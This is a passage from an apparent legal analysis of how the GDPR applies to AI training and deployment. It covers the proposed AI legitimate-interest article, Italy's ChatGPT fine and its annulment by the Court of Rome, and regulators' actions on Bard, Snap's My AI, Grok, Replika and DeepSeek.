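| Either | No | The GDPR does not apply to operating the model, and the earlier breach does not affect it. The law still covers any new personal data that people enter. |

The hospital in Ghent that downloads the Dublin company's model is in the second company's position. It has to carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. It should check where the data came from, including whether any was obtained through a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. After a public ruling against the developer, the hospital can't plausibly say it didn't know about it.

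How thoroughly the hospital must investigate depends on the risk its use of the model poses to the people in the training data. If it runs the model behind a filter that blocks names, a short review of the developer's documents may be enough. If it opens the model to the public without filters, regulators can expect a more thorough review. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. A regulator may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive because it is the provider's own assessment.

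This is a sensible amount of work for a large hospital with lawyers but unrealistic for a dental practice. Neither can inspect a training set that the developer keeps secret. Most deployers will probably rely on the developer's summary and the absence of a ruling, so the check will catch few models other than notorious ones.

In the scenario with an anonymous model, a developer could train unlawfully, show that its model contains no personal data, and go on using it. Regulators can still punish the training, and the EDPB requires more than a claim of anonymity. But a fine may cost a large developer less than losing the model would. Under the Hamburg authority's view that no language model contains personal data, this would apply to every language model. Some countries are stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection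 rules.

### A special article for AI

The Digital Omnibus would add a provision on legitimate interest for AI to the GDPR. Under the Commission's draft Article 88c, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a controller may process personal data to develop and operate AI as a legitimate interest within the meaning of Article 6(1)(f), unless other EU or national law explicitly requires consent. The law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the GDPR, marked up with the Commission's changes, shows that the draft also required enhanced transparency and gave people an unconditional right to object.

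Supporters of the article want legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, considers the article a gain because uncertainty about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. CERRE also criticises the Commission's text for not defining the "operation" of AI, leaving out the interests of third parties and allowing member states to reintroduce a consent requirement.

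Regulators doubted that the article was needed. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor noted that Opinion 28/2024 already allows developers to use legitimate interest in some cases. If legislators kept the article, the regulators wanted it to refer explicitly to the three-step test, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*. According to beck-live, two German lawyers, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, also concluded that the article essentially confirms existing law.

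The governments first dropped the article and then brought it back. The Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, explained the deletion in an internal note in April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). It argued that the article would add no legal certainty, that the GDPR applies to all technologies alike, and that singling out one legal basis could undermine the controller's duty to choose the right one for each case. It also thought that an unconditional right to object might be hard to implement for AI.

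Ireland took over the presidency in July and revived the article as Article 88bis. A leaked Irish draft removed the Commission's safeguards on data minimisation, transparency and objection, as well as an exclusion for children, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from ETUCE, which represents Europe's teachers' unions. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the next version, dated 2 October, restored a right to object after several countries pressed for it. Spain still wanted companies to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed a rule specific to one technology.

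### Lawful by default?

When the Council settled its position in October, noyb argued that the text makes any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. On noyb's reading, a company would no longer have to show that its interest outweighs people's rights, because the law would assume it. This would apply even to people who have never been customers of an AI company, and to things they typed into a chat or social network decades ago. noyb also argued that the text's safeguards add nothing, because they only refer to the right to object in Article 21 and the general duties of controllers in Article 24, which apply anyway.

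Cornelißen reads the Council's text as letting developers train without consent but still requiring them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because Article 88bis refers controllers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. noyb itself had reported in February that regulators believed companies would still have to carry out the three-step test under the Commission's version, which also referred to Article 6(1)(f).

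The reply is the stronger argument on the wording. A controller that relies on Article 6(1)(f) must meet all its conditions, including necessity, and nothing in the reported text suspends them. A developer that scraped patients' posts from a closed support group could still fail to meet them. But noyb has a point about how the article might work in practice. The article would make it nearly impossible for a regulator to find that a developer's interest is not legitimate, and a court may assume that legislators meant a new article to change something. ETUCE made this argument against the September draft, warning that the article could create a presumption that AI processing has great value for society and so bias the balancing test from the start. The vague word "operation" adds to the worry, because it could cover an employer that runs its staff's emails through a chatbot as well as a developer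 that trains one.

The safeguards add almost nothing. Article 21 currently gives people a right to object only if the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. According to Cornelißen, the Council would extend this right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This is a small gain, since developers rarely use another basis. On this point, the Council's version protects people less than the Commission proposal it amends, because Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection on compelling grounds.

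The Council's rule on sensitive data might change more for the Dublin company than Article 88bis would. Developers could have such data in their training sets incidentally, but could not collect it on purpose. A developer that found sensitive data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The company would then have an exception covering the information about the colleague's depression, and would no longer need to argue from a judgment about search engines.

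Reports conflict on how Germany voted. noyb writes that Germany supported the text the Council approved, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany voted against it. Cornelißen also reports a vote against, but relies on that report and so does not independently confirm it. Germany's reported complaints concern cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of a prior study of the bill's effects, so it may have accepted the article on AI and still rejected the package as a whole.

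The two members of Parliament leading the negotiations disagree. Ströbele Romero reports that Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, told a consumer event in the autumn that she accepts no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla of the EPP called for a real deregulation agenda and argued that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

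## What regulators did about ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to act against ChatGPT. Four months after the chatbot's launch, when about 1.8 million people in Italy were using it each month, the Garante asked its developer, OpenAI, what legal basis it had for training on people's data. Over the next three years the Garante forced ChatGPT offline, set conditions for its return and fined OpenAI €15 million. A court then annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

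### A bug and an emergency order

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company had no establishment in the EU at the time, so it had no lead regulator there.

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations and, in some cases, a subscriber's name, email address and the last four digits and expiry date of their payment card. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, the bug affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active in those hours, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day and emailed the people affected. It also notified the Irish regulator within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, because it was about to set up an Irish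 subsidiary and assumed that the Irish regulator would tell the others, but the Garante learned of the breach from the press.

On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order gave four reasons besides the bug. OpenAI had not told people that it trained on their data, and it had no apparent legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT made false statements about people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. In response, OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT from Italy.

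News coverage of a bug led to the first official examination of how ChatGPT used personal data, four months after the product's release. OpenAI had only a draft impact assessment at the time, and the Garante had not seen it.

### Nine conditions for return

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
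|---|---|
| A notice telling everyone, including people who don't use ChatGPT, how OpenAI trains on their data | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| A link to the notice that people see before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| A tool for objecting to training on data that OpenAI got from elsewhere, such as the web | Offered an online form |
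| A tool for correcting false statements, or for erasing the data if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
| Consent or legitimate interest, instead of a contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest |
| An easy way for users to keep their conversations out of training | Offered an opt-out form |
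| An age gate when the service returned | Asked for a date of birth, blocked under-13s and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
| A plan for proper age verification, to be in place by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age verification company |
| An information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without agreeing them first |

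On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions due that month, and it restored access.

None of the Garante's conditions concerned the model's capabilities. The closest was the correction tool, which could change ChatGPT's answers about a person. The Garante did not ask what else the model could do or require any test of it, although OpenAI had added its more powerful GPT-4 model to the paid service only weeks earlier. To show that it protected its users, including children, OpenAI volunteered that outside experts had looked for harmful answers before GPT-4's release and that it had built filters against illegal and violent content. The Garante summarised this evidence but still found that OpenAI should have checked users' ages.

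Age verification created its own privacy problem. Users could prove their age to Yoti with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, and OpenAI received only the result and a session number. OpenAI wrote a separate impact assessment for this system. By OpenAI's account, the selfie tool had an error of 1.79 years, so it could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old.

### OpenAI's paperwork

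During its investigation the Garante asked OpenAI for evidence of how it had justified training on personal data. The dates of the documents became the centre of the case:

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **11 January 2023.** OpenAI and its outside lawyers start work on an impact assessment that includes a legitimate interest assessment.
- **24 February 2023.** They complete a first draft.
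- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI updates its privacy policy to mention its legitimate interests in developing its services.
- **19 May 2023.** OpenAI sends the Garante the impact assessment, updated that day.
- **20 November 2023.** After a further request, OpenAI sends a separate legitimate interest assessment with no date on it.

Under the GDPR, a controller must choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data, and the accountability principle requires it to be able to prove that it did. Nothing in the case file showed that OpenAI had chosen one by the day of ChatGPT's launch. The earliest dated draft was from 24 February, almost three months after the launch, and another document was undated, so it could not show when OpenAI made the choice. OpenAI later explained that its first draft of the legitimate interest assessment was also from 24 February, which meant that it too came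 after the launch.

The Garante also thought that an ordinary reader of OpenAI's privacy policy would not take "developing" or "improving" a service to mean training an AI model on what they typed. The policy was available only in English and had no information for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose posts were in the training data. OpenAI acknowledged at a hearing in April 2024 that those people had no way to opt out until the Garante stepped in.

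OpenAI's main defence was that the GDPR didn't yet apply when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It said the release was a free preview to support its research, and that it had neither planned nor foreseen a major consumer service. It argued that the law began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that the law applies when a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, whether or not the service becomes popular. Anyone in Italy could open ChatGPT from the first day, and OpenAI's lawyers were working on GDPR documents six weeks later.

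The Garante had the better argument, because OpenAI's view would give every new website a grace period that ended at some unknown point after Europeans noticed it.

OpenAI also argued that it had been open about its methods. It had published more than 170 posts, papers and other documents since 2016, and those on its earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 described training on public web data. The Garante saw no reason why the public would have looked for these documents, especially since OpenAI itself was surprised by the public's interest in its work. Finally, OpenAI pointed out that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and was answering questions from many regulators at once. The Garante replied that companies must have the staff their activities require.

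The Garante punished OpenAI for failing to show that it had chosen any legal basis for the training in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interest could be that basis, and sent the question to Ireland's regulator. Because the charge concerned timing, a developer with a careless assessment dated 29 November would have fared better on it than one with a careful assessment dated 24 February.

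The Garante didn't charge OpenAI under Article 35 for lacking a finished impact assessment at launch, though the dates seem to support one. It used the assessment only as evidence about the legal basis and did not examine how OpenAI had rated the risks. The case therefore gives developers almost no guidance on what a good impact assessment for a chatbot looks like.

The Garante dated the infringement from ChatGPT's launch, though OpenAI had already collected its data and trained the underlying model in the United States. On that approach, the GDPR might not catch a foreign developer's project early, because a developer with no customers in Europe might not have to justify its training until it offers Europeans a finished product. The Dublin company has to do so before it downloads any data.

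### The fine

The Garante announced no further measures against ChatGPT's operation, but on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, or about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. It divided the sum into three parts:

- €9 million for the missing legal basis, the poor notices and the lack of age checks
- €5.68 million for failing to carry out the information campaign as ordered
- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the Italian authority

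The bug that started the case accounted for about 2% of the fine, and the information campaign for more than a third. On 15 May 2023 *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought advertising space in that newspaper and *La Stampa*. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with the regulator and that a day of newspaper coverage would not reach the general public. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante also found inadequate.

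The Garante fined OpenAI €5.68 million, a large sum for a mishandled publicity campaign, because people who didn't use ChatGPT had no other way to learn that OpenAI had probably trained on their data, and so could not object. It estimated that the training might have involved the data of the entire Italian population. As an additional penalty, it ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign for six months on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

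The Garante classed all the infringements as negligent. It counted the scale of the processing and OpenAI's competitive advantage against the company, and counted the changes OpenAI had made since April 2023 in the company's favour.

### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. The Garante had also charged OpenAI with breaking this rule, but it made no finding because it considered the problem ongoing and therefore a matter for the Irish regulator.

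OpenAI argued in its defence that it had warned users from the start that ChatGPT could be wrong, and that a November 2023 study had found its models made things up less often than its main competitors' models. If someone reported a false statement, the company would try to correct it with further training. If that failed, it would filter the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. At the hearing, OpenAI added that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once software has split it into tokens. Hamburg's regulator published a similar argument three months later.

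On 13 April 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT so that national authorities, which had no lead regulator among them, could coordinate their investigations. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the taskforce's May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views". The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide facts, but it thought users would probably take ChatGPT's answers as accurate, including answers about people. It therefore said OpenAI had to explain clearly how the system produces text and how unreliable that text can be. It added that OpenAI would still have to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement after giving this explanation, and that technical impossibility would not excuse breaking the GDPR.

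Several complaints show why a warning may not be enough. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date and could block it only with a filter that would also suppress other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Polish regulator opened an investigation in September 2023 after a researcher complained that ChatGPT had produced false information about him and that OpenAI had neither corrected it nor fully answered his request for his data.

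A filter is a reasonable remedy for the Norwegian, who presumably doesn't want a chatbot to discuss him at all, but a poor one for a public figure, because it would remove the person from the answers along with the wrong birthday. Either way, the model itself stays the same. The accuracy rule takes a system's purpose into account, so OpenAI can fairly argue that a text generator need not meet the standard of a population register. That argument might excuse a wrong birthday, but it is hard to think of a purpose that would excuse an invented murder conviction.

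### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the fine and the new campaign in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision on the first ground alone, holding that the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

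The judgment depends on four dates. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead regulator. The Garante imposed its fine in November 2024.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which it treated as authoritative guidance although it isn't binding. Under that opinion, pending proceedings pass to the regulator of the country where the company has set up, and jurisdiction can change until there is a final decision. The court held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have handed it to Ireland in February 2024.

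The Garante had argued that the rule covers only infringements that are still going on. It had therefore sent Ireland the accuracy issue and kept the infringements it regarded as finished, such as the failure to report the breach by the March 2023 deadline. It relied on a passage where the EDPB says the question arises mainly with continuing infringements. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". Long-running infringements are more likely to overlap with a change of establishment.

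The court also found the Garante's approach impractical. Lawyers often disagree about whether an infringement has ended, so a judge would have to examine the infringement before knowing which regulator was allowed to examine it. One investigation could also be split between two authorities, as this one had been. Other national regulators with open cases against OpenAI had sent their whole files to Ireland, which the court took as confirmation of its reading.

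Because the court accepted the first ground, it did not consider the other nine, which included whether the GDPR applied to ChatGPT on launch day, whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis in time, and whether the fine was too high. OpenAI paid only its own legal costs and the cost of the guarantee. The case did not cover the conditions of April 2023, so the changes to ChatGPT came from the Garante's quick, provisional order and not from the decision it took 19 months to prepare.

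The Garante could challenge the judgment only before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, and there is no public sign that it has. In June, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, described the Italian case as closed "for now".

### Can anyone still judge the launch?

ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to survive, since the case "merely changes hands" and the Irish regulator will presumably address them. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) doubt that the Irish regulator has the power to do so. They argue that a lead regulator has its power because a company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If opening an Irish subsidiary removes the power of every other authority but gives Ireland none over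 earlier conduct, nobody can punish that conduct. They warn that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel, could escape in the same way by opening an EU office before any of them reaches a decision.

The scholars' complaint that the court ignored the difference between finished and continuing infringements is too harsh, because the judge discussed it at some length. Their argument about Ireland is stronger. The court quoted the GDPR's definition of cross-border processing, which refers to the activities of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none before 2023. But under the EDPB's opinion, which deals with exactly this situation, the new lead regulator continues the case, and that would be pointless if it could not rule on what had already happened. The Irish regulator could reasonably go ahead on that basis. If it fined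 OpenAI for the launch, though, the company could use the scholars' argument on appeal, and they are probably right that the Court of Justice will have to settle the matter.

Ireland's regulator has published no decision on the ChatGPT matters referred to it. The Austrian regulator forwarded noyb's complaint in September 2024, and the Garante sent questions about accuracy and legitimate interest that November. The Irish regulator was still handling noyb's complaint in March 2025. A year later, when the Court of Rome ruled, no European regulator other than the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. OpenAI was one of the companies whose AI products the Irish regulator supervised informally, so the regulator may have influenced ChatGPT without a formal ruling, though outsiders can't tell how much.

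The lead regulator rule is useful because, without it, a company with a popular website can face investigations in all 30 countries that apply the GDPR, each with its own questions and deadlines. OpenAI's complaint about its workload in 2023 was probably sincere. The EDPB can also overrule the lead regulator. When Ireland proposed a fine for WhatsApp, other authorities objected, and the EDPB made Ireland impose a much higher one, €225 million, in 2021.

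But the rule also lets a company influence who will judge it, and when. PPC Land (2026) points out that any careful legal team would have advised OpenAI to set up in Ireland, whatever its motive. The court made no finding on motive, and OpenAI says it had begun work on the subsidiary before the breach. The lesson for a national regulator is to use its urgent powers early or finish quickly. It can still take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, even if the lead regulator is in another country. Those measures are temporary, though, and the decision that failed in Italy was the permanent one.

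### Outside the EU

Regulators in countries without a lead regulator rule had fewer problems of this kind. In July 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) for not reporting within 24 hours that the leak from the same bug affected 687 people there. The Garante later set a fine more than a hundred times as large for the same failure to report, though fewer people were affected, but it collected none of the money.

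In June 2023, Japan's data protection authority warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent and told it to explain in Japanese, to users and non-users, why it used personal data. These demands overlap with Italy's conditions on notices, but Japan did not interrupt the service.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it. In May 2026 the Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reports. They therefore ruled, under a different law, on a question that the Court of Rome never reached. Canada's federal privacy act for businesses generally requires consent and has no broad equivalent of legitimate interest, so OpenAI could not rely on the argument it used in Italy. The finding is a problem for developers that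 train on scraped text and want to operate in Canada, but it doesn't show that the same training would be unlawful under the GDPR.

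## How regulators changed other AI launches

The Garante began examining ChatGPT four months after its release. A company is supposed to do an impact assessment before it processes anyone's data. Other cases better show whether regulators can change an AI product in time, and how much the assessment contributes.

### Bard's late arrival in Europe

Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023. In May it extended Bard to about 180 countries and territories, but left out the EU. In June it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to launch Bard in the EU within days. The regulator objected publicly that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment or any supporting documents, and Google postponed the launch.

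Bard opened in the EU on 13 July. According to the regulator, Google had by then become more open about its use of data and had changed its user controls. Google also agreed to review the product and report back after three months.

The regulator achieved this without issuing an order. Google probably didn't have to submit its assessment, but it was expected to have one, so the regulator could ask for the assessment and say publicly that it hadn't seen it. The duty to write an assessment can therefore help a regulator even when a company never formally consults it.

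Still, a month is a short time to study a new chatbot, and the changes the regulator announced concerned information and settings. Neither Google nor the regulator has published the assessment or the three-month report. Google may have made the changes because of what it found in its assessment, or because it wanted to launch before the end of summer.

### Did Google have to assess PaLM 2?

When Bard reached the EU in July 2023, it ran on PaLM 2, a language model Google had announced that May. On 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into the model. The commission is examining whether Google complied with "any obligations that it may have had" to carry out an impact assessment before it processed Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2.

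This is the most direct test so far of whether training a general-purpose model triggers an assessment. The regulator's cautious wording leaves Google room to argue that none was required. If one was required, it was due before training, so an assessment of the finished chatbot would have come too late.

The inquiry also came too late to affect the model. By September 2024, Google had moved its chatbot to Gemini, a newer family of models. A decision would still be a useful precedent on whether other developers have to assess a model before training it.

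Ireland's Data Protection Commission had published no decision on PaLM 2 by early December 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not include PaLM 2 among the large cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025. Another Irish inquiry into Google, about its use of location data, began in 2020 and ended with a €403 million fine in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). At that pace, a decision on PaLM 2 would come in 2030, though it might come sooner because the question is narrower.

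In 2025 the Irish regulator faulted an impact assessment for facial matching software that Ireland's Department of Social Protection had been using for years when people registered for a public services card. The regulator found that the assessment lacked required details on necessity, proportionality and risk. For this and other breaches, it fined the department a total of €550,000 and ordered it to stop the biometric processing within nine months unless it could establish a valid legal basis. The department has appealed.

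### Five assessments of Snap's My AI

The fullest public record of a regulator judging a chatbot's impact assessment comes from Britain, which kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed the assessment for My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, which is popular with teenagers.

Snap's chatbot, My AI, runs on OpenAI's technology. When a user writes to it, Snap sends OpenAI the message along with some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user is under 18, their city if they share their location, and Snap's instructions for the chatbot. Snap checks OpenAI's reply against a list of terms before showing it. If a message suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to go with the reply.

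Snap began considering the idea in January 2023 and launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. It gave the chatbot to all British users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) lists five successive impact assessments:

| Date in 2023 | Where the case stood |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Three days before the launch for subscribers |
| 13 April | Six days before the launch for everyone |
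| 19 May | The day the ICO formally demanded the documents |
| 26 May | A week later |
| 22 November | Almost seven weeks after the ICO threatened to stop My AI |

OpenAI completed the first draft of its ChatGPT assessment on the same day, 24 February, after ChatGPT had launched. Snap had an assessment before its product went on sale, and the dispute was about the quality of that assessment.

The ICO had difficulty obtaining Snap's assessment. Snap asked for a meeting in March, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the general launch. When the ICO then asked informally for the assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and preferred to answer general questions about generative AI. After the ICO formally demanded the assessment, Snap sent the latest version, then redacted copies of the earlier ones, and finally full copies on 5 June.

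On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to make Snap stop processing British users' data for My AI until it had revised its assessment and the ICO had confirmed that the assessment complied with the law. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the commissioner, John Edwards, called the provisional findings evidence of a "worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children and other users before launch.

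The four early assessments rated each risk in a table, using single words such as "probable" and "significant" without explaining the ratings. They barely discussed advertising, how long Snap kept the data, or how a chatbot that people treat as a friend might collect more sensitive information than a search box.

The biggest gap was that the two assessments Snap completed before making My AI available to everyone contained no measures specifically for children, even though Snap had written that the risks were "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. This group was also overrepresented in the trial, because Snap often tests new features on its subscribers, who are its keenest users. People aged 13 to 17 were about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily British users in 2024, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the weeks before the general launch.

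### A "high" that Snap meant as "medium"

All four early assessments rated the risk to teenagers as high even after safeguards, and recorded that Snap accepted that risk. Given that rating, Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before the launch, but Snap did not.

Snap told the ICO that the rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had agreed on "medium" at a series of meetings just before the launch, but someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed as the team copied the rating into later versions. The ICO said that Snap's account of its process was somewhat inconsistent and that an important error had survived four rounds of a supposedly rigorous procedure. It still accepted the explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

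The explanation is believable but hardly reassuring. If the wrong word stood next to the group most at risk for almost nine months, the people running My AI were probably not using the assessment to make decisions. Yet that word determined whether Snap had to consult the regulator, and Snap could correct it afterwards.

### What the revised assessment achieved

Snap's November assessment was much more thorough. It described step by step how data moved among Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, gave user numbers and retention periods, and analysed seven general risks, including biased or harmful answers and teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support. For each risk, it explained the rating and discussed safeguards Snap had rejected. It then went through the 15 principles of Britain's code on designing online services for children.

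In December 2023 Snap also rewrote the notice that users see when they first open My AI, to make them less likely to share sensitive details. The early assessments had relied on the old notice's warning against sharing confidential information, but Snap had moved that warning to a support page without explaining why. By February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account.

On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the revised assessment met the requirements of Article 35 and closed the case without a penalty. It had checked whether Snap considered the right questions, but mostly did not assess whether its answers were correct. For example, Snap concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine. The ICO took no position on this, although it had evidence that users were telling My AI sensitive things. It also did not examine whether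 Snap had a valid legal basis.

This restraint has some support in case law. In a dispute over police facial recognition, the High Court of England and Wales held that an assessment requires reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry, and fails if it starts from a plainly false premise or is clearly lacking. Under that standard, a regulator can more easily fault a company that hasn't considered a risk than one that has considered it and reached a conclusion that suits its interests.

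The ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and told companies to assess risks rigorously before bringing products to market. But Snap offered My AI for almost nine months with assessments that the regulator had provisionally found inadequate, and never had to suspend it. The ICO made no final finding on whether the launch had broken the law. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it can launch with a weak assessment and improve it if the regulator objects. However, the ICO was dealing with a new kind of product, and its threat led Snap to produce a better assessment within weeks.

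### X, Grok and the limits of talks

Snap was slow to cooperate but eventually did. The case of the social network X tested what a regulator can do when talks fail. In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but it didn't offer people a way to opt out until July. The Irish regulator had been discussing the plan with X for months and said it was surprised that X had gone ahead.

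On 6 August the regulator asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop the training. Two days later X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent on 4 September, and the regulator ended the case. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead regulator had used such powers over AI before. The lawyers Kelly and O'Shea took the case as a sign that the regulator was willing to escalate if it still saw a risk to people.

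The action was fast, but it came three months after the training began. X's commitment covered the posts but not what Grok had already learned from them. The court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. On the day the case ended, the regulator asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models.

In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. The inquiry covers the legal basis, transparency, and whether X could reuse posts people had made for other reasons. The regulator had sent X several rounds of questions and was still gathering information at the end of the year, according to its annual report.

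### Sexualised images

Around the turn of 2026, X users found that they could use Grok to turn ordinary photos of real people into images of them undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users produced and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. Women, celebrities and politicians were also victims, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

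In January X limited image generation to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. That month the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has its own risk assessment requirement. In February the Irish regulator opened a GDPR inquiry that covers whether X had carried out the impact assessment required by Article 35. It had announced no outcome by early December. Canada's federal privacy commissioner found in June that Grok deepfakes had violated privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

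In this case, the trigger for review was closely related to the harm. A photo of someone's face is personal data, and editing it is processing. People had been misusing software to undress strangers for years, so an assessor who asked how users might hurt the person in the picture would quickly have thought of this risk. X may have skipped the assessment, missed the risk, or noted it and launched anyway, but outsiders can't tell which without the documents.

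EU legislators responded by banning AI tools for making such images. The ban took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or should enforce the ones it has. There is a good case for the ban even if enforcement was the main problem, because a ban doesn't leave the company to judge whether a feature is too risky, as an impact assessment does.

### Replika and DeepSeek

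Italy's regulator, the Garante, has been the quickest to stop products already on the market. It first acted against Replika, a virtual companion app from the San Francisco company Luka. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, the Garante barred Luka from processing the data of people in Italy.

The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and the chatbot sent some of them sexual messages unsuitable for minors. The Garante could act on these concerns under data protection law. Luka couldn't use a contract as the legal basis for processing children's data, for example, because children cannot enter into such a contract under Italian law.

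The Garante lifted the ban that June on condition that Luka made changes, including an age check and a better privacy notice. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis by the date of the ban, and that the new age check still had flaws. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. The fine came more than two years after the temporary ban, which had taken effect at once.

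In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, where it got the data, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

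Italy's order against DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described the company as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The order protects Italians who would otherwise have entered private information into the app. But it doesn't stop Italian companies from using the model, because DeepSeek had published the weights, and a company could download them and run the model on its own computers.

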